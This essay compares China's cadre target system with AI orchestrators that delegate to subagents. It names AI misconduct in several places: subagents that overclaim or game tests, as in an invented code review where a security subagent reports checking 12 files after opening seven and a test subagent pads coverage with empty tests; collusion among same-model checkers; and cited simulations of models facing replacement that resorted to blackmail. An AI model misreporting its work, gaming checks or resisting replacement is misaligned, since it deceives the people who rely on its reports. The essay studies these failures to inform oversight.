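# Delegated numerical targets in China's cadre evaluation system and in hierarchies of AI agents

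## How China sets and grades targets for its officials

China's target responsibility system assigns officials numerical targets through signed agreements and grades them on the results. It grew out of the reforms that followed Mao Zedong's death in 1976. It covers both Party and government officials, known as cadres, because the Chinese Communist Party controls senior appointments in both. Each year county and township leaders are told how much tax to remit, how much industry to build and how many births to allow, and at the end of the year a higher office turns the results into a score. Researchers have followed the system closely since the 1990s. It is one of the main ways Beijing governs the country, and it goes wrong in ways that do not seem peculiar to China, because a superior sets a number, a subordinate both does the work and reports on it, and the superior sees mostly the report.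 Groups of AI agents in which one agent divides a task and assigns the parts to others have the same basic structure.

### Who grades whom

China has five levels of government: the centre, provinces, cities, counties and townships. (A "city" here, also called a prefecture, is a large region with several counties under it.) Targets can pass down through all five. Kostka and Goron (2020), in *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China*, describe a chain in which each government decides how to divide its target among the units below it. Some governments set their subordinates more demanding targets than they received themselves, a practice known as target amplification.

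Each level also chooses and grades the leaders directly below it, so a city grades its county leaders and a county grades its township leaders. This has been the practice since 1984, as Su and Tao (2024) explain in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*. Before then, the Party managed appointments two levels down. The organisation department, the Party's personnel office at each level, handles this work. The Party secretary and the head of government in each place bear nearly all the pressure. Ordinary staff who spoke to Wang (2018) for *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era* treated the evaluation as a formality that meant filling in a daily log, but a township head said it was "almost killing cadres".

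The leader signs the agreement as a contract with the level above. Edin (2003), in *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China*, found such contracts in every area she visited during seven months of fieldwork in 12 counties on the prosperous coast between 1996 and 1999. Each field of work has its own contract. For 1997, the head of one fast-growing Shandong township pledged industrial output of 700 million yuan, sales of 830 million and profits of 54 million, along with two named investment projects, one of them a plant for fire-resistant brick. Elsewhere, a township mayor pledged a birth rate of ten per thousand. The Party secretary signed a 20-page contract on public order.

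At the end of the year, the county calculates a total score for each township and each official, and ranks them. One Zhejiang county rated 59 of 357 officials excellent, 292 competent, four basically competent and two incompetent. Bonuses depend on the township's rank. In 1995, all state cadres in a middling township in southern Jiangsu got a bonus of 4,600 yuan, and the three leaders got 30% more. Rank also affects reputation. One county praised the top 15% of its cadres and shamed the bottom 5% at its big year-end meeting.

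It is harder to pin down how much of a leader's own grade comes from numbers. A handbook that Edin cites gives work achievements 60 to 70% of the evaluation. In Gong'an, a county in Hubei, Wang found that 40% of a leader's score in 2016 came directly from the score of his or her organisation. In Su and Tao's account, opinion counts for far more. They point out that under the national rules of 2009, achievement is one of five headings, alongside virtue, ability, diligence and integrity, and that the leader's peers and immediate subordinates fill in the form. When the city of Yueyang in Hunan assesses a county Party secretary, it gathers the county's other leaders, its department heads and leaders from its townships to tick a grade under each heading. The national rules require that they first receive a sheet of facts about the year's results, so the figures inform the vote but don't determine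 it.

### Hard, soft and veto targets

Hard targets are measurable and count heavily, with tax revenue the standard example. Soft targets, such as cultural work, count for little. Missing a veto target (*yipiao foujue*, or "one-vote veto") cancels credit for everything else. In the 1990s the two nationwide veto targets were family planning and public order, and counties could add their own. One Zhejiang county added cremation, to keep graves from taking up productive land. Localities also defined what counted as a breach of public order. In another Zhejiang county, Edin reports, a breach was an embezzlement of more than 200,000 yuan, a violent death, or a demonstration of more than 50 people.

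Suppose a city grades a county's Party secretary on four scored targets, worth 100 points in total, and one veto target. The secretary loses points in proportion to any shortfall on a scored target and earns nothing extra for beating one.

| Target | Kind | Level set | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | Hard | 800 million yuan | 840 million yuan | 35 of 35 |
| Industrial investment | Hard | 2 billion yuan | 2.1 billion yuan | 35 of 35 |
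| Homes newly connected to clean water | Hard | 5,000 | 4,500 | 18 of 20 |
| Cultural events | Soft | 20 | 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Demonstrations of more than 50 people | Veto | None | One | Cancels the total |

The secretary's 93 points are worth nothing, so a neighbour with 84 points and no protests that year ranks higher. The soft target has little effect on the score, since dropping the cultural events altogether would have lost the secretary only five more points. A sensible secretary graded this way would drop the events early and send the staff to talk to anyone planning to march.

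Real sheets are longer and less lopsided. The one that Laiwu, a district of Jinan in Shandong, used for its township leaders in 2017 had 38 items and 1,000 points. According to Su and Tao, the heaviest single items were construction projects and attracting investment, at 100 points each, and fiscal revenue, at 80, but Party-building work, split into eleven parts, made up 23% of the total. Every veto item concerned social rather than economic matters.

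### From the 1980s to Xi Jinping

Su and Tao list rules going back to 1979, when the Party's central organisation department issued its opinions on how to assess cadres. In 1988 the department set guidelines for grading local leaders every year, with criteria as concrete as industrial output and remitted taxes. Under national civil service rules introduced in 1993, an official needed two years in a row at excellent, or three in a row at competent or better, to qualify for promotion. Two years at incompetent were supposed to end in dismissal. But Su and Tao date the system's working in practice to the second half of the 1990s, which would make it too late to explain the fast growth of the years before.

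The target system's side effects appeared almost immediately. *Selective policy implementation in rural China* (O'Brien and Li, 1999) describes how local officials pressed villagers to pay their taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, but ignored the less measurable policies that forbade officials to overcharge or coerce the same villagers. The paper attributes this pattern to the way the Party managed its cadres, including the targets and the habit of each level answering only to the one above it.

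Edin interpreted the same selectivity differently. She argued that the centre was still in control and got what it ranked first, and that relieving peasants of excessive levies was a lower priority. Her evidence offers some support for this, since higher levels found a way to measure public complaints once they decided these were urgent. One Zhejiang county began counting complaint letters against its township leaders only in 1999. Goals described as hard to measure may often have been ones that higher levels did not yet think worth measuring. Counting letters is an imperfect measure, though, because a leader can also reduce the number by frightening the people who write them.

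The lists of targets grew to include production safety, mass complaints and social security, according to John Burns (2011) on the IMF's public finance blog. Burns also noted that Beijing had pushed since the early 1990s for clearer and more standard measures. Environmental targets were added from 2006. Kostka and Goron record five binding environmental targets in the five-year plan that began that year, nine in the next plan and 12 in the one after, most of them with veto status.

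Wang argues that by the time of Xi Jinping, who took over the Party in late 2012, the old ranking of targets no longer described practice. Wang draws on 45 interviews and internal documents gathered in 2014, 2016 and 2017 from four provinces, mainly from one county in each. In Gong'an, economic development fell from 60% of a township's score in 2014 to 42% in 2016, while Party-building work, which includes the fight against corruption, rose from 15% to 27%. Numerical scoring had also spread to tasks that were not previously scored this way. "What we have are all hard targets," a township official in Hebei said. Gong'an's 2016 dossier filled 64 pages, and under the county's 2015 rules, a leader lost half a point each time they were caught drinking at lunch on a working day.

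The veto had also weakened. Several provinces shortened their lists of veto items, Anhui to five, and missing a veto target often meant dropping only one award tier. One county lost its provincial "outstanding" title for 2012 over a veto on Party discipline and clean government, but its Party secretary and county head each received 40,000 yuan. Under such rules, the secretary in the invented sheet would drop about one award tier and keep some of the money. The purpose of a veto could change too. In the 1990s the contracts had been about holding down births, but in 2013 Lixin county, in Anhui, reserved its population-control veto for scandals in enforcement: forced abortions or forced contraception that became major cases, and illegal fees that caused an outcry.

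Wang makes a strong case about veto targets but a weaker one about the rest. The falling weights come from one county over three years, and the economy still carried the most weight there at the end of that period. Despite what the official in Hebei said, a sheet that puts a number on every task can give some of those numbers far more weight than others. Two officials in Zhejiang told Wang that veto targets were still a "red line". The three labels still describe real mechanisms, but finding out which targets dominate in a given county now requires reading its sheet. The rules have also changed. National regulations from 2019 warn against grading leaders solely on GDP rankings or, as Su and Tao emphasize, solely on opinion votes. In 2026 the Party ran a campaign on officials' performance.

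### Do good results earn promotion?

Bonuses matter much less to officials than their careers, and much of the literature assumes that officials pursue targets because good results lead to promotion. Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether that link exists.

Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, studied top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. Better economic performance made promotion more likely and loss of office less likely, and a leader's average performance over the whole tenure mattered more than any single year. They interpreted this as evidence that Beijing uses its control over personnel to encourage growth. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), who studied the advancement of members of the Party's Central Committee, emphasized connections instead. Su and Tao place them among the researchers who favor factional ties over performance as the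 explanation for promotion. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim take a middle position in *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*. They found that growth was associated with promotion for provincial leaders between 1993 and 2009, and more strongly for those who had once worked in the same branch of government as a top politician.

The level of office may explain part of the disagreement. In *Does Performance Matter?*, Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) studied Party secretaries and heads of government in provinces, cities and counties who were appointed between 1999 and 2007. Economic performance counted for more at lower levels than at higher ones, even after they controlled for political connections. They argue that a capable but disloyal official is dangerous near the top but fairly harmless in a county, so rulers can reward competence at the bottom but must prioritize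 loyalty higher up.

Later work has challenged some of the positive findings. After correcting errors in the data, a team that included Su and Tao could not reproduce Li and Zhou's result. *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021) summarizes Wiebe's re-examination of the main papers that claimed to find promotion by merit in cities. Wiebe reported that their results came from data errors or did not hold up under reasonable changes to the model. Landry's older study of mayors between 1990 and 2000, *The Political Management of Mayors in Post-Deng China*, also found that a city's economic performance made little difference to promotion or removal.

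Su and Tao then ran their own test on provincial leaders from 1978 to 2020. In all such work, talent, which no dataset records, could raise both a province's growth and its leader's prospects. Su and Tao therefore compared each leader with himself or herself at different times. A governor's talent stays the same when the top leadership in Beijing changes, but he or she can gain or lose a patron. In these comparisons, having worked closely with the top leader improved the chance of promotion, but growth did not.

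The evidence now leans against the view that economic growth helps provincial leaders win promotion. For county leaders, the finding of Landry and colleagues still makes it plausible that good results help. Most of the known score sheets come from counties and townships, while much of the debate about promotion concerns provinces and cities, so the two bodies of research are hard to combine. Manion (2023), reviewing the field in *Political Selection in China*, argues that detailed evidence on how selection works poses major challenges to the statistical studies.

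Su and Tao stress that the Party assesses and promotes officials through separate procedures under separate rules, with no formal path from a rating to a higher post. The 1993 rules did set a minimum grade for promotion, but it excluded hardly anyone. In the Zhejiang county with 357 graded officials, 351 were rated competent or better.

This matters for explaining why officials distort the numbers. If promotion follows growth, officials inflate growth figures to win promotion, and removing growth from the evaluation should reduce the inflation. If patrons decide promotions, officials must have some other motive, such as the bonus, the fear of a veto or a superior who wants good news, and changing the evaluation criteria may do little. Beliefs complicate this further, because an official who thinks that results count will act on that belief even where regressions find no effect. The safest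 claims assume only that officials want a good score, since money and public ranking depend on the score however promotion works. Claims that assume officials want a good score in order to be promoted are disputed, and they are also the hardest to apply to AI agents, which have no careers.

### Four kinds of failure

Officials can get a good score without serving the goal behind it. They do so in four ways, and a check that catches one can miss another.

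Falsification means reporting a figure or an action that the reporter's own records contradict. For example, a county falsifies if its tax office books 780 million yuan but the county reports 840 million. Burns pointed out that for years the provinces' GDP figures had added up to more than the national figure, and attributed this partly to local agencies that monitored their own governments' targets and tailored the reports. Such a gap is a reason to doubt the figures as a whole, but it doesn't show which provinces knew their own numbers were false.

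In effort distortion, officials report truthfully on real work that improves the measured result but undermines the goal behind it. The rural cadres in O'Brien and Li, for example, collected the taxes but disregarded the limits on what they could take from villagers. An auditor who compared the tax ledger with the report would find nothing wrong.

Cosmetic compliance is real activity staged so that evaluators see compliance, with little effect on the goal. In November 2011 an official at a city tourism bureau in Hubei put off an interview with Wang to attend a banquet. The guests came from a village that the bureau was supposed to be lifting out of poverty, and the banquet was the poverty work. "It is what it is," the official said. (By June 2016 the same man had a posting in a village, four hours' drive from the city.)

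In collusion, a supervising level of government helps the level below it hide a failure from the level above them both. The city in the invented example would be colluding if it learned of the demonstration and, because the province would mark the city down too, helped the county record the event as a market-day crowd. Zhou Xueguang (2010), in *The Institutional Logic of Collusion among Local Governments in China*, uses the word more broadly, for alliances among local governments that compromise the original intention of a policy, and treats them as a persistent feature of the Chinese bureaucracy. O'Brien wrote in a published comment on Zhou's article that, if Zhou is right, the centre announces far more than anyone could carry out, and its rule depends on local officials ignoring a good part of it.

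## How AI agents delegate work, and when the comparison with officials holds

The city in the last example could hide a demonstration because the province read the city's report and not the county's files. AI agents that delegate work also depend on reports. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine or a code editor, reads the result and decides what to do next. When a task is large, one agent, the orchestrator, can split it among other agents, the subagents. Whoever delegates is a principal, so the orchestrator is the principal of its subagents, and the person who made the request is the principal of the orchestrator.

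### From request to report

Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes the usual sequence. The orchestrator decides whether to delegate and how many subagents to start, and it writes a brief for each one. A subagent normally starts with standing instructions and tools but none of the earlier conversation. The brief is all the orchestrator passes on, so it has to include any file name, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. The subagent works alone, often in parallel with others, and returns only its final message. The orchestrator reads that message, may condense it again, and answers the person. Subagents can start their own subagents, so one request can grow into a tree with several levels.

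Anthropic advises orchestrators to give each subagent a distinct concern or question rather than a range of lines. It estimates that a review of a few hundred lines of code rarely needs more than about ten subtasks.

AI agents delegate mainly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that subagents are valuable because they keep material out of the orchestrator's context, not because they are fast. In a 2025 article quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic's engineers similarly described subagents as a way to compress a large body of material. The orchestrator therefore lacks the details by design. Provinces delegate for much the same reason, since nobody in a provincial capital could read every township's ledgers.

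### What the orchestrator does not see

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) specifies what an orchestrator and its subagent pass to each other in a system that answers hard questions by searching the web. The orchestrator sends a brief, *b*. The subagent's run depends on *b* alone and is a series of thoughts, tool calls and results that ends in a report, *r*. The orchestrator's record then gains only *r*, not the steps that led to it.

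One test question was to identify an Australian motorway from seven clues. The orchestrator started three subagents, and all three identified it as the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The clue about the builders did not quite fit, so the orchestrator started two more subagents, one of them to check the contractors, before giving the correct answer. It never received the first three subagents' searches or the pages they had passed over.

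Lan and colleagues try to make up for this in two ways. The brief must explain why the subtask matters, what the orchestrator has already found and which leads it has ruled out. The subagent must attach a source link to every important conclusion, and the orchestrator seems to use these links. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 26.4% of the orchestrator's tool calls opened a web page and only 11.1% ran a search, which Lan and colleagues attribute to checking the subagents' sources. Links are much less useful for catching what a subagent failed to look for than for checking what it found, because no single page would show that no other motorway fits the clues.

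Subagents can also run out of turns or context before they finish. On BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find hard-to-find facts online, many subagents reached the limit of 50 turns. A subagent that fills its context window must write its report immediately, even if it hasn't finished its task. Claude Code does label the output as partial when a subagent stops at its turn limit.

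### Training and instructions

An official's target agreement sets out both a task and the reward for completing it. AI agents receive rewards and instructions at different times. Rewards come during training, when developers grade the model's attempts at many tasks and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make highly graded behaviour more likely. Instructions come later, as text, when the model is in use, and they affect what it does in that conversation without changing its weights.

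Lan and colleagues tested whether instructions and training improve delegation. They gave DeepSeek V3.2, a large open model, a tool for starting subagents and only a bare description of how to call it, and its score on 200 BrowseComp questions rose from 47.7 to 50.0. Full instructions on when to delegate and how to write a brief raised it to 57.7. The same instructions had no effect on Tongyi DeepResearch, a much smaller model, which never started a subagent. After training on examples of successful delegation, it sent more than 70% of its calls as orchestrator on BrowseComp to subagents, and its score on the full benchmark rose from 43.4 to 68.1. Part of that gain came from better general research habits, since the trained model also outperformed the original with the delegation tool switched off.

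How the examples for imitation were chosen matters for the comparison with officials. An orchestrator's run qualified only if its final answer was right, and a subagent's run only if its orchestrator got the right answer. Runs with invented citations were excluded. But a subagent that skipped half its work could still become an example if the other agents made up for it.

Developers can also train a model on written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that its description of the values Anthropic intends for Claude plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Instructions given at run time control a model less firmly. Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, so Claude Code's standard setup adds a line telling it not to start subagents unless asked. Anthropic warns developers that this line "only steers"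 the model. To guarantee a limit, developers have to cap the depth of the tree, the number of subagents running at once or the total spending, which the software enforces whatever the model does.

A subagent approaches each assignment with habits that a grader rewarded during training on other tasks. The orchestrator can give it instructions but cannot reward it.

### Hidden information and hidden action

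In what economists call the principal-agent problem, one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal), knows more about the work and may want a different result. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the idea to groups of language models. They distinguish hidden information from hidden action. Under hidden information, the agent has information about itself that the principal lacks when choosing it, as when an orchestrator picks a subagent without information on whether it can do the job. Under hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does after being chosen.

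Their argument that both kinds of gap exist among AI agents has two premises. The first is that subagents pick up information they do not automatically share. The second is that a principal that wanted all of it would have to collect and process every tool call, document and line of reasoning. For a person, checking all this soon takes longer than doing the work. An orchestrator runs out of context, and even when everything fits, models tend to lose track of details in long texts. So some information that matters to the task stays with the subagent. Kolt (2026), in the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, adds that the person at the top may know even less about a subagent than the orchestrator does, and asks which of them the subagent should disclose its conduct to.

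In economic theory, a common solution to hidden action is to pay for results. Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with a mine owner who cannot see whether a miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and any other find is worth $500. A wage of *w* dollars gives the miner √*w* units of utility, and working hard takes away 10. On a flat wage the miner shirks, so the owner pays nothing and expects a profit of $1,000. Rauba and colleagues conclude that if the owner instead pays $100 for a $2,000 find, the miner will work hard and expected profit will rise to about $1,433.

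That $100 bonus is too small, because hard work is worth ⅔ × 10 − 10 = −3.3 to the miner, while shirking is worth ⅓ × 10 = 3.3. The miner works hard only if ⅔√*w* − 10 ≥ ⅓√*w*, which requires a bonus of at least $900. The owner would then expect a profit of $900, less than from an unpaid miner who shirks. Paying for results can cost more than it brings in when the results depend heavily on luck. A county that pays bonuses based on one year's investment figures faces the same problem.

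The terms of principal-agent theory fit AI agents better than its models do. Most of the models assume a principal who knows every action open to the agent, is at least as capable as the agent and can enforce a contract. An orchestrator may not know what shortcuts a subagent could take, and it has no contract to enforce. Small changes in the assumptions can also change a model's results. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying where problems may arise than for predicting how large they will be.

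### Four conditions for carrying a finding over

Misreporting by Chinese officials persists for four reasons. Officials gain from a good score even when the goal suffers, and their superiors see little beyond the report. The office best placed to check the report often has a stake in it, as the city did in the demonstration. And nobody can repeat the work, such as a county's work in 2016, to see whether the result comes out the same.

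A finding about officials applies to AI agents only to the extent that its premises also hold for them. Four things may need to be similar: the motive, the gap in information, the independence of the checker and the resources needed to repeat the work. Few findings depend on all four. Effort distortion requires only a motive and a poor measure, while collusion depends mainly on who does the checking.

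A subagent has no career or bonus to work for. Kolt points out that fines, prison and disgrace do not deter a system that does not value money, freedom or reputation. Building in such values would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to manage. But training may supply a substitute motive. If graders reward answers that look complete, a model can learn to make its reports look complete. Kolt cites research in which models flattered people or strategically withheld information.

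Rauba and colleagues go further and argue that models can develop their own goals. They rely on simulations in which models facing replacement sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. Those models deceived people and companies under an explicit threat. A subagent checking a dozen files faces no such threat, so a learned habit of pleasing graders is a more plausible motive. For subagents, this is so far an inference from how developers train models. The benchmark OverclaimBench tests for one likely symptom, overclaiming, in which an agent's final report claims work that its transcript shows it did not do.

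While a subagent is working, the information gap between it and its orchestrator is at least as wide as the one between a county and its city. The orchestrator can't visit to inspect the work, and it hears no gossip. Once the work is done, the gap can be far narrower. Claude Code, for example, stores each subagent's transcript, including its messages, tool calls and tool results, in a separate file that outlasts the main conversation. Kolt notes that developers can build agents to keep detailed records automatically. A county's ledgers, by contrast, are kept by people who answer to the county's leaders.

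A person or a model still has to read the subagents' transcripts, which may not all fit in the orchestrator's context window. SearchSwarm's orchestrator has a window of 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and each subagent has 64,000, so two full transcripts would fill the orchestrator's window. On the BrowseComp questions it answered correctly, the orchestrator most often made three to five calls to subagents. A separate checker could read the transcripts one at a time. Even then, a transcript records actions well but reasons poorly, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation that produced its answer. The checker could easily tell whether a subagent opened a file, but would find it harder to tell whether the subagent understood it.

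**Independence.** A Chinese city and its counties have different leaders who share an interest in good news. Two AI agents may be more closely linked, as copies of the same model. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a subagent runs on the same model as the main conversation unless the developer chooses another, so a checker may well be a copy of the agent it checks. The copy has no favours to return and no past relationship to protect, but it probably has the same blind spots. Replacing it with another copy would change nothing, whereas moving an official to another county at least breaks up local friendships.

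Anthropic gives orchestrators the option of using a second wave of subagents to check the first wave's findings. The check adds more when the second wave tends to make different mistakes from the first. Kolt warns that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that a failure would do more damage once people trusted the monitoring. But a developer can choose a different model for the checker by changing one line in a file, which is far easier than finding an official from outside the system.

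AI agents differ most from officials in that their work can be repeated. An orchestrator can give the same brief to a new subagent and compare the two reports, or change one sentence of the brief to see what changes in the report. Kolt observes that researchers can run experiments on AI agents that they could never run on people. Repeating a subtask costs money, but little compared with governing a county for another year. Constellation Research reported Anthropic's 2025 estimate that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and repeating one subtask uses only part of that. Repetition doesn't help once an agent has sent an email or deleted a database, and copies of one model may agree only because they make the same mistake.

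### Is there really a second party?

The best argument against the comparison comes from Lan and colleagues. They describe SearchSwarm as a single agent managing its own memory, because all its subagents are the same model as the orchestrator, started again with different input. On that view, the brief and the report are notes the agent writes to itself, and it makes little sense to look for a conflict of interest between their writer and reader. Kolt's observation that AI agents often lack competence rather than motivation also weakens the comparison. An official who inflates the tax revenue knows the real figure, but a subagent that misreports its work may have lost track of it, in which case studies of dishonest officials would seem to help little in explaining the error.

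An orchestrator and a subagent can share every weight and still know different things, because the orchestrator has not read what the subagent read. Their aims may also differ slightly, since the orchestrator is told to produce a correct answer and the subagent is told to finish a subtask. An incompetent agent can also have different aims from its principal. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, treats an agent's alignment (how far its preferences match the principal's) and its capability (how well it can satisfy its own preferences) as separate quantities that can occur in any combination. In their example, one self-driving car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the beach road, and another takes the wrong road because it cannot work out the best one. Better route-finding would help only the second passenger.

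Falsification and overclaiming both produce reports that contradict the record, and a checker can often establish the contradiction without knowing whether the reporter was dishonest or confused. The objection does rule out much of the comparison with officials, though. Promotion, patronage and rivalry between neighbouring counties have no obvious counterpart among copies of a model, and a team can fail without any bad motive if each member leaves the checking to the others. Findings about how to compare reports with records carry over best to AI agents, because the comparison catches mistakes as well as lies. Findings about incentives apply mainly to training, because that is where models are rewarded.

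### A code review split three ways

Suppose a developer changes 12 files in an online shop's payment code and asks an orchestrator to review the change and bring its tests up to standard before release. The orchestrator starts three subagents, one each for style, security and tests. Anthropic uses the same division as an illustration.

| Subagent | Brief | What the transcript records | Final report |
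|---|---|---|---|
| Style | List every departure from the team's style guide in the 12 files | Opens 12 files, finds nine departures | Nine departures in 12 files |
| Security | Read all 12 files and look for ways to steal card data or alter a payment | Opens seven files, finds nothing, stops | No weaknesses in 12 files |
| Tests | Add tests until they run at least 80% of the changed lines | Starts at 71%, adds tests that run the code but never check its output, ends at 82% | 82%, target met |

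The orchestrator receives only the last column and tells the developer that the code has nine small style problems, no security weaknesses and enough tests.

The style report is accurate. The security report overclaims, because the subagent never opened five of the files. The test report is true, but the work behind it shows effort distortion, because the new tests would still pass if the shop charged every customer twice. If the style subagent had padded its list with 40 remarks about blank lines to look thorough, that would have been cosmetic compliance. If the security subagent had admitted to reading only seven files, but the orchestrator had still reported 12 to the developer, the orchestrator would have been colluding with it.

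A simple script could show that the security report is false by counting the files opened in the stored transcript. That check wouldn't reveal the problem with the test subagent's work, because the subagent did everything it reported, so somebody has to read the tests. If the orchestrator gives that job to a fourth subagent running on the same model, it may accept the empty tests for the same reason the other subagent wrote them.

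The developer could also have the orchestrator repeat the security review, which takes one more subtask. If the new subagent opens all 12 files and finds a security hole in the ninth, the earlier all-clear was wrong. Repeating the test work takes more care because the first subagent has already changed the code, so each attempt needs its own clean copy, which Claude Code can provide.

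## Dividing a goal into targets for each level

Chinese governments divide economic growth targets by territory, whereas the orchestrator in the code review divided its task by subject. Provinces have usually set higher growth targets than the central government, and cities have set higher ones still, although each level could adopt the target set above it unchanged. National growth is roughly the average of provincial growth, weighted by the size of each province's economy, so if every province grew by 5%, the country would too.

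Each year a local government negotiates its growth target with the level above it and announces the agreed figure to the local People's Congress, as Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) explain in *Taming Cycles*. The central government keeps its own expectations for each province secret.

### How much each level adds

In *Target Setting in Tournaments* (2017, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2019), Li, Liu and colleagues collected growth targets from government plans going back to 1986. They put provincial five-year targets at 10 to 30% above the central one, but their figures range from 9% above in the late 1980s to 53% above in 2011–2015.

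| Plan period | Central target | Average provincial target | Provinces above the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | 7.5% | 8.15% | 69% |
| 1991–1992 | 6.0% | 6.83% | 50% |
| 1993–1995 | 8.5% | 10.37% | 83% |
| 1996–2000 | 8.0% | 10.45% | 94% |
| 2001–2005 | 7.0% | 8.98% | 100% |
| 2006–2010 | 7.5% | 10.15% | 100% |
| 2011–2015 | 7.0% | 10.70% | 100% |
| 2016–2020 | 6.55% | 7.68% | 84% |

The plan that began in 1991 has two rows because Deng Xiaoping toured the south in 1992 to revive market reform, and governments then rewrote their targets. Before the tour, more than a quarter of provinces set targets below the central government's, but afterwards provinces treated the central target as a minimum.

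Cities raised growth targets further, and from 2004 to 2012 their average target was 2 to 3 percentage points above the provincial average. In 2011 the central target was 8%, the average provincial target was 11% and the average city target was 13.7%. The gap between cities and provinces then shrank quickly, to half a percentage point in 2015. Li and colleagues link the change to Xi Jinping, who told officials in 2014 to accept a "New Normal" of slower growth.

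Some provinces continued to set targets well above the national one. For 2023, when the national target was about 5%, Hainan's was about 9.5% and Jiangxi's about 7%, according to Yang (2025), in *Discussion*, a set of comments on *Taming Cycles*. By 2026 most of the gap had closed. *What can we learn from China's provincial-level GDP targets?* (2026) reports a median provincial target of 5%, with only six of the 31 provinces above it and six below. The average weighted by the size of each province's economy was also 5.0%, the same as the national target of the three previous years. Over the past decade the weighted average had exceeded the national target by 0.67 percentage points. Target amplification is therefore well documented for the years up to about 2014, but it is much weaker now.

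### A contest for promotion

Why would a province ask for more growth than the centre wants? Li and colleagues answer with a Tullock contest, a model in which effort raises a competitor's chance of winning but never guarantees it. The city leaders in a province compete for one promotion. If a city grows at rate *y* and the province has set target *t*, its leader receives a score *g*(*y*, *t*), and the chance of promotion is

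*p* = *g*(*y*, *t*) ÷ (the sum of all contestants' scores).

A higher target makes promotion more sensitive to growth, so leaders work harder. The paper's simplest score is *g* = *a* + *y* − *t*, where *y* is growth, *t* is the target, and *a* is set here to 5. A city that grows by 10% against a target of 10% scores 5, and one more percentage point of growth would raise its score by a fifth. Against a target of 12%, the same city scores 3, and one more point would raise its score by a third.

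A target can usefully demand only so much effort, because working harder is a burden and only one contestant wins. Suppose promotion is worth *V*, effort *x* has a disutility of ½*cx*², and there are *k* equally placed contestants. Each has a 1/*k* chance of winning, so competing is worthwhile only if *V*/*k* is at least ½*cx*². If the target demands more effort than that, some leaders give up, and growth falls.

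How hard leaders work depends on the elasticity *e*, the percentage by which the score rises when growth rises by 1%. When every leader makes the best choice given what the others do, *cx*² = *Ve*(*k* − 1)/*k*². The province gains by raising the target, and with it *e*, until effort reaches the limit of 2*V*/*k*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the best target:

*e* = 2*k*/(*k* − 1).

The value of promotion and the burden of effort cancel out, so for a given growth rate, the target depends only on the number of contestants. With more contestants, each has a smaller chance of winning and gives up sooner, so the superior must set a lower target.

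For the simple score, *e* = *y*/(*a* + *y* − *t*). With *y* = 10 and *a* = 5, the best target is 10 + 5/*k*, where *k* is the number of subordinates. The centre, which oversees 31 provincial leaders, should therefore choose about 10.16%, and a province with ten cities should choose 10.5%. In the paper's explanation, amplification occurs because the centre has more subordinates than a typical province and so sets a lower target.

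In this example the gap is only a third of a point, whereas provinces actually added 2 to 3 points for most of the period. Changing *a* doesn't widen the gap, because it moves both targets equally. Other scoring rules could produce a larger gap, but the simple version predicts one that is in the right direction and far too small. The number of contestants also cannot explain why the gap between cities and provinces collapsed between 2011 and 2015, because China had almost exactly the same provinces and cities throughout. The model can explain that collapse only if the weight given to growth changed.

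The most distinctive evidence for the model comes from comparing provinces, because it predicts that provinces with more cities will set lower targets. A plain count of cities shows no clear effect. Li and colleagues then count only the largest cities that together produce 70% of a province's output, reasoning that the leaders of small cities have little chance of promotion anyway. Each additional city in this count is associated with a five-year target 0.13 points lower. They also find that western provinces raised their targets by about a tenth, relative to others, after Beijing began subsidising development in the west in 2000. The model predicts this, but so would almost any account in which officials aim higher when growth becomes easier.

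The model's premise, that growth improves a city leader's chance of promotion, is less well supported. Wiebe's re-examination of the literature called it into doubt. In the paper's own estimates, from 517 yearly contests between 2003 and 2014, growth had a significant effect only after the researchers controlled for the officials' age, tenure, education and post.

### Other reasons to aim high

One of two rival explanations that Li and colleagues test is that a province may announce a high target to advertise its potential and attract money from the level of government above. If so, places with higher targets should have received larger fiscal transfers, but they did not. This is a weak test, since transfers are mainly meant to help poor regions, and a superior can show favour in other ways, such as easier credit or project approval.

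An official might also set a high target to show loyalty, but the targets that city leaders chose for themselves had no detectable effect on their promotion.

Chang and colleagues suggest a motive that neither test addresses, which is that a target above what the superior expects provides a safety margin. If the centre wants 6% and a province tells its cities to aim for 7%, the province can still meet the centre's target when its cities fall slightly short of theirs. The provinces' record fits this explanation. According to *What can we learn from China's provincial-level GDP targets?*, 16 of the 31 provinces missed their own targets in 2025, and Heilongjiang has met its target once in the last eleven attempts. Targets that governments miss this often cannot all be the minimum their superiors will tolerate. Unlike the contest, the safety margin explanation does not depend on growth leading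 to promotion.

### What the high targets cost

Adding a safety margin to a target can do harm because local governments spend heavily to reach the higher figure, as *Taming Cycles* shows. Chang and colleagues found that local targets rise quickly in booms and come down slowly in slowdowns. Before 2008, when the economy was booming, national growth beat the national target by more than 2 percentage points in almost every year. After 2010, growth slowed faster than local targets came down, and many cities were still trying to meet targets that reflected the earlier boom.

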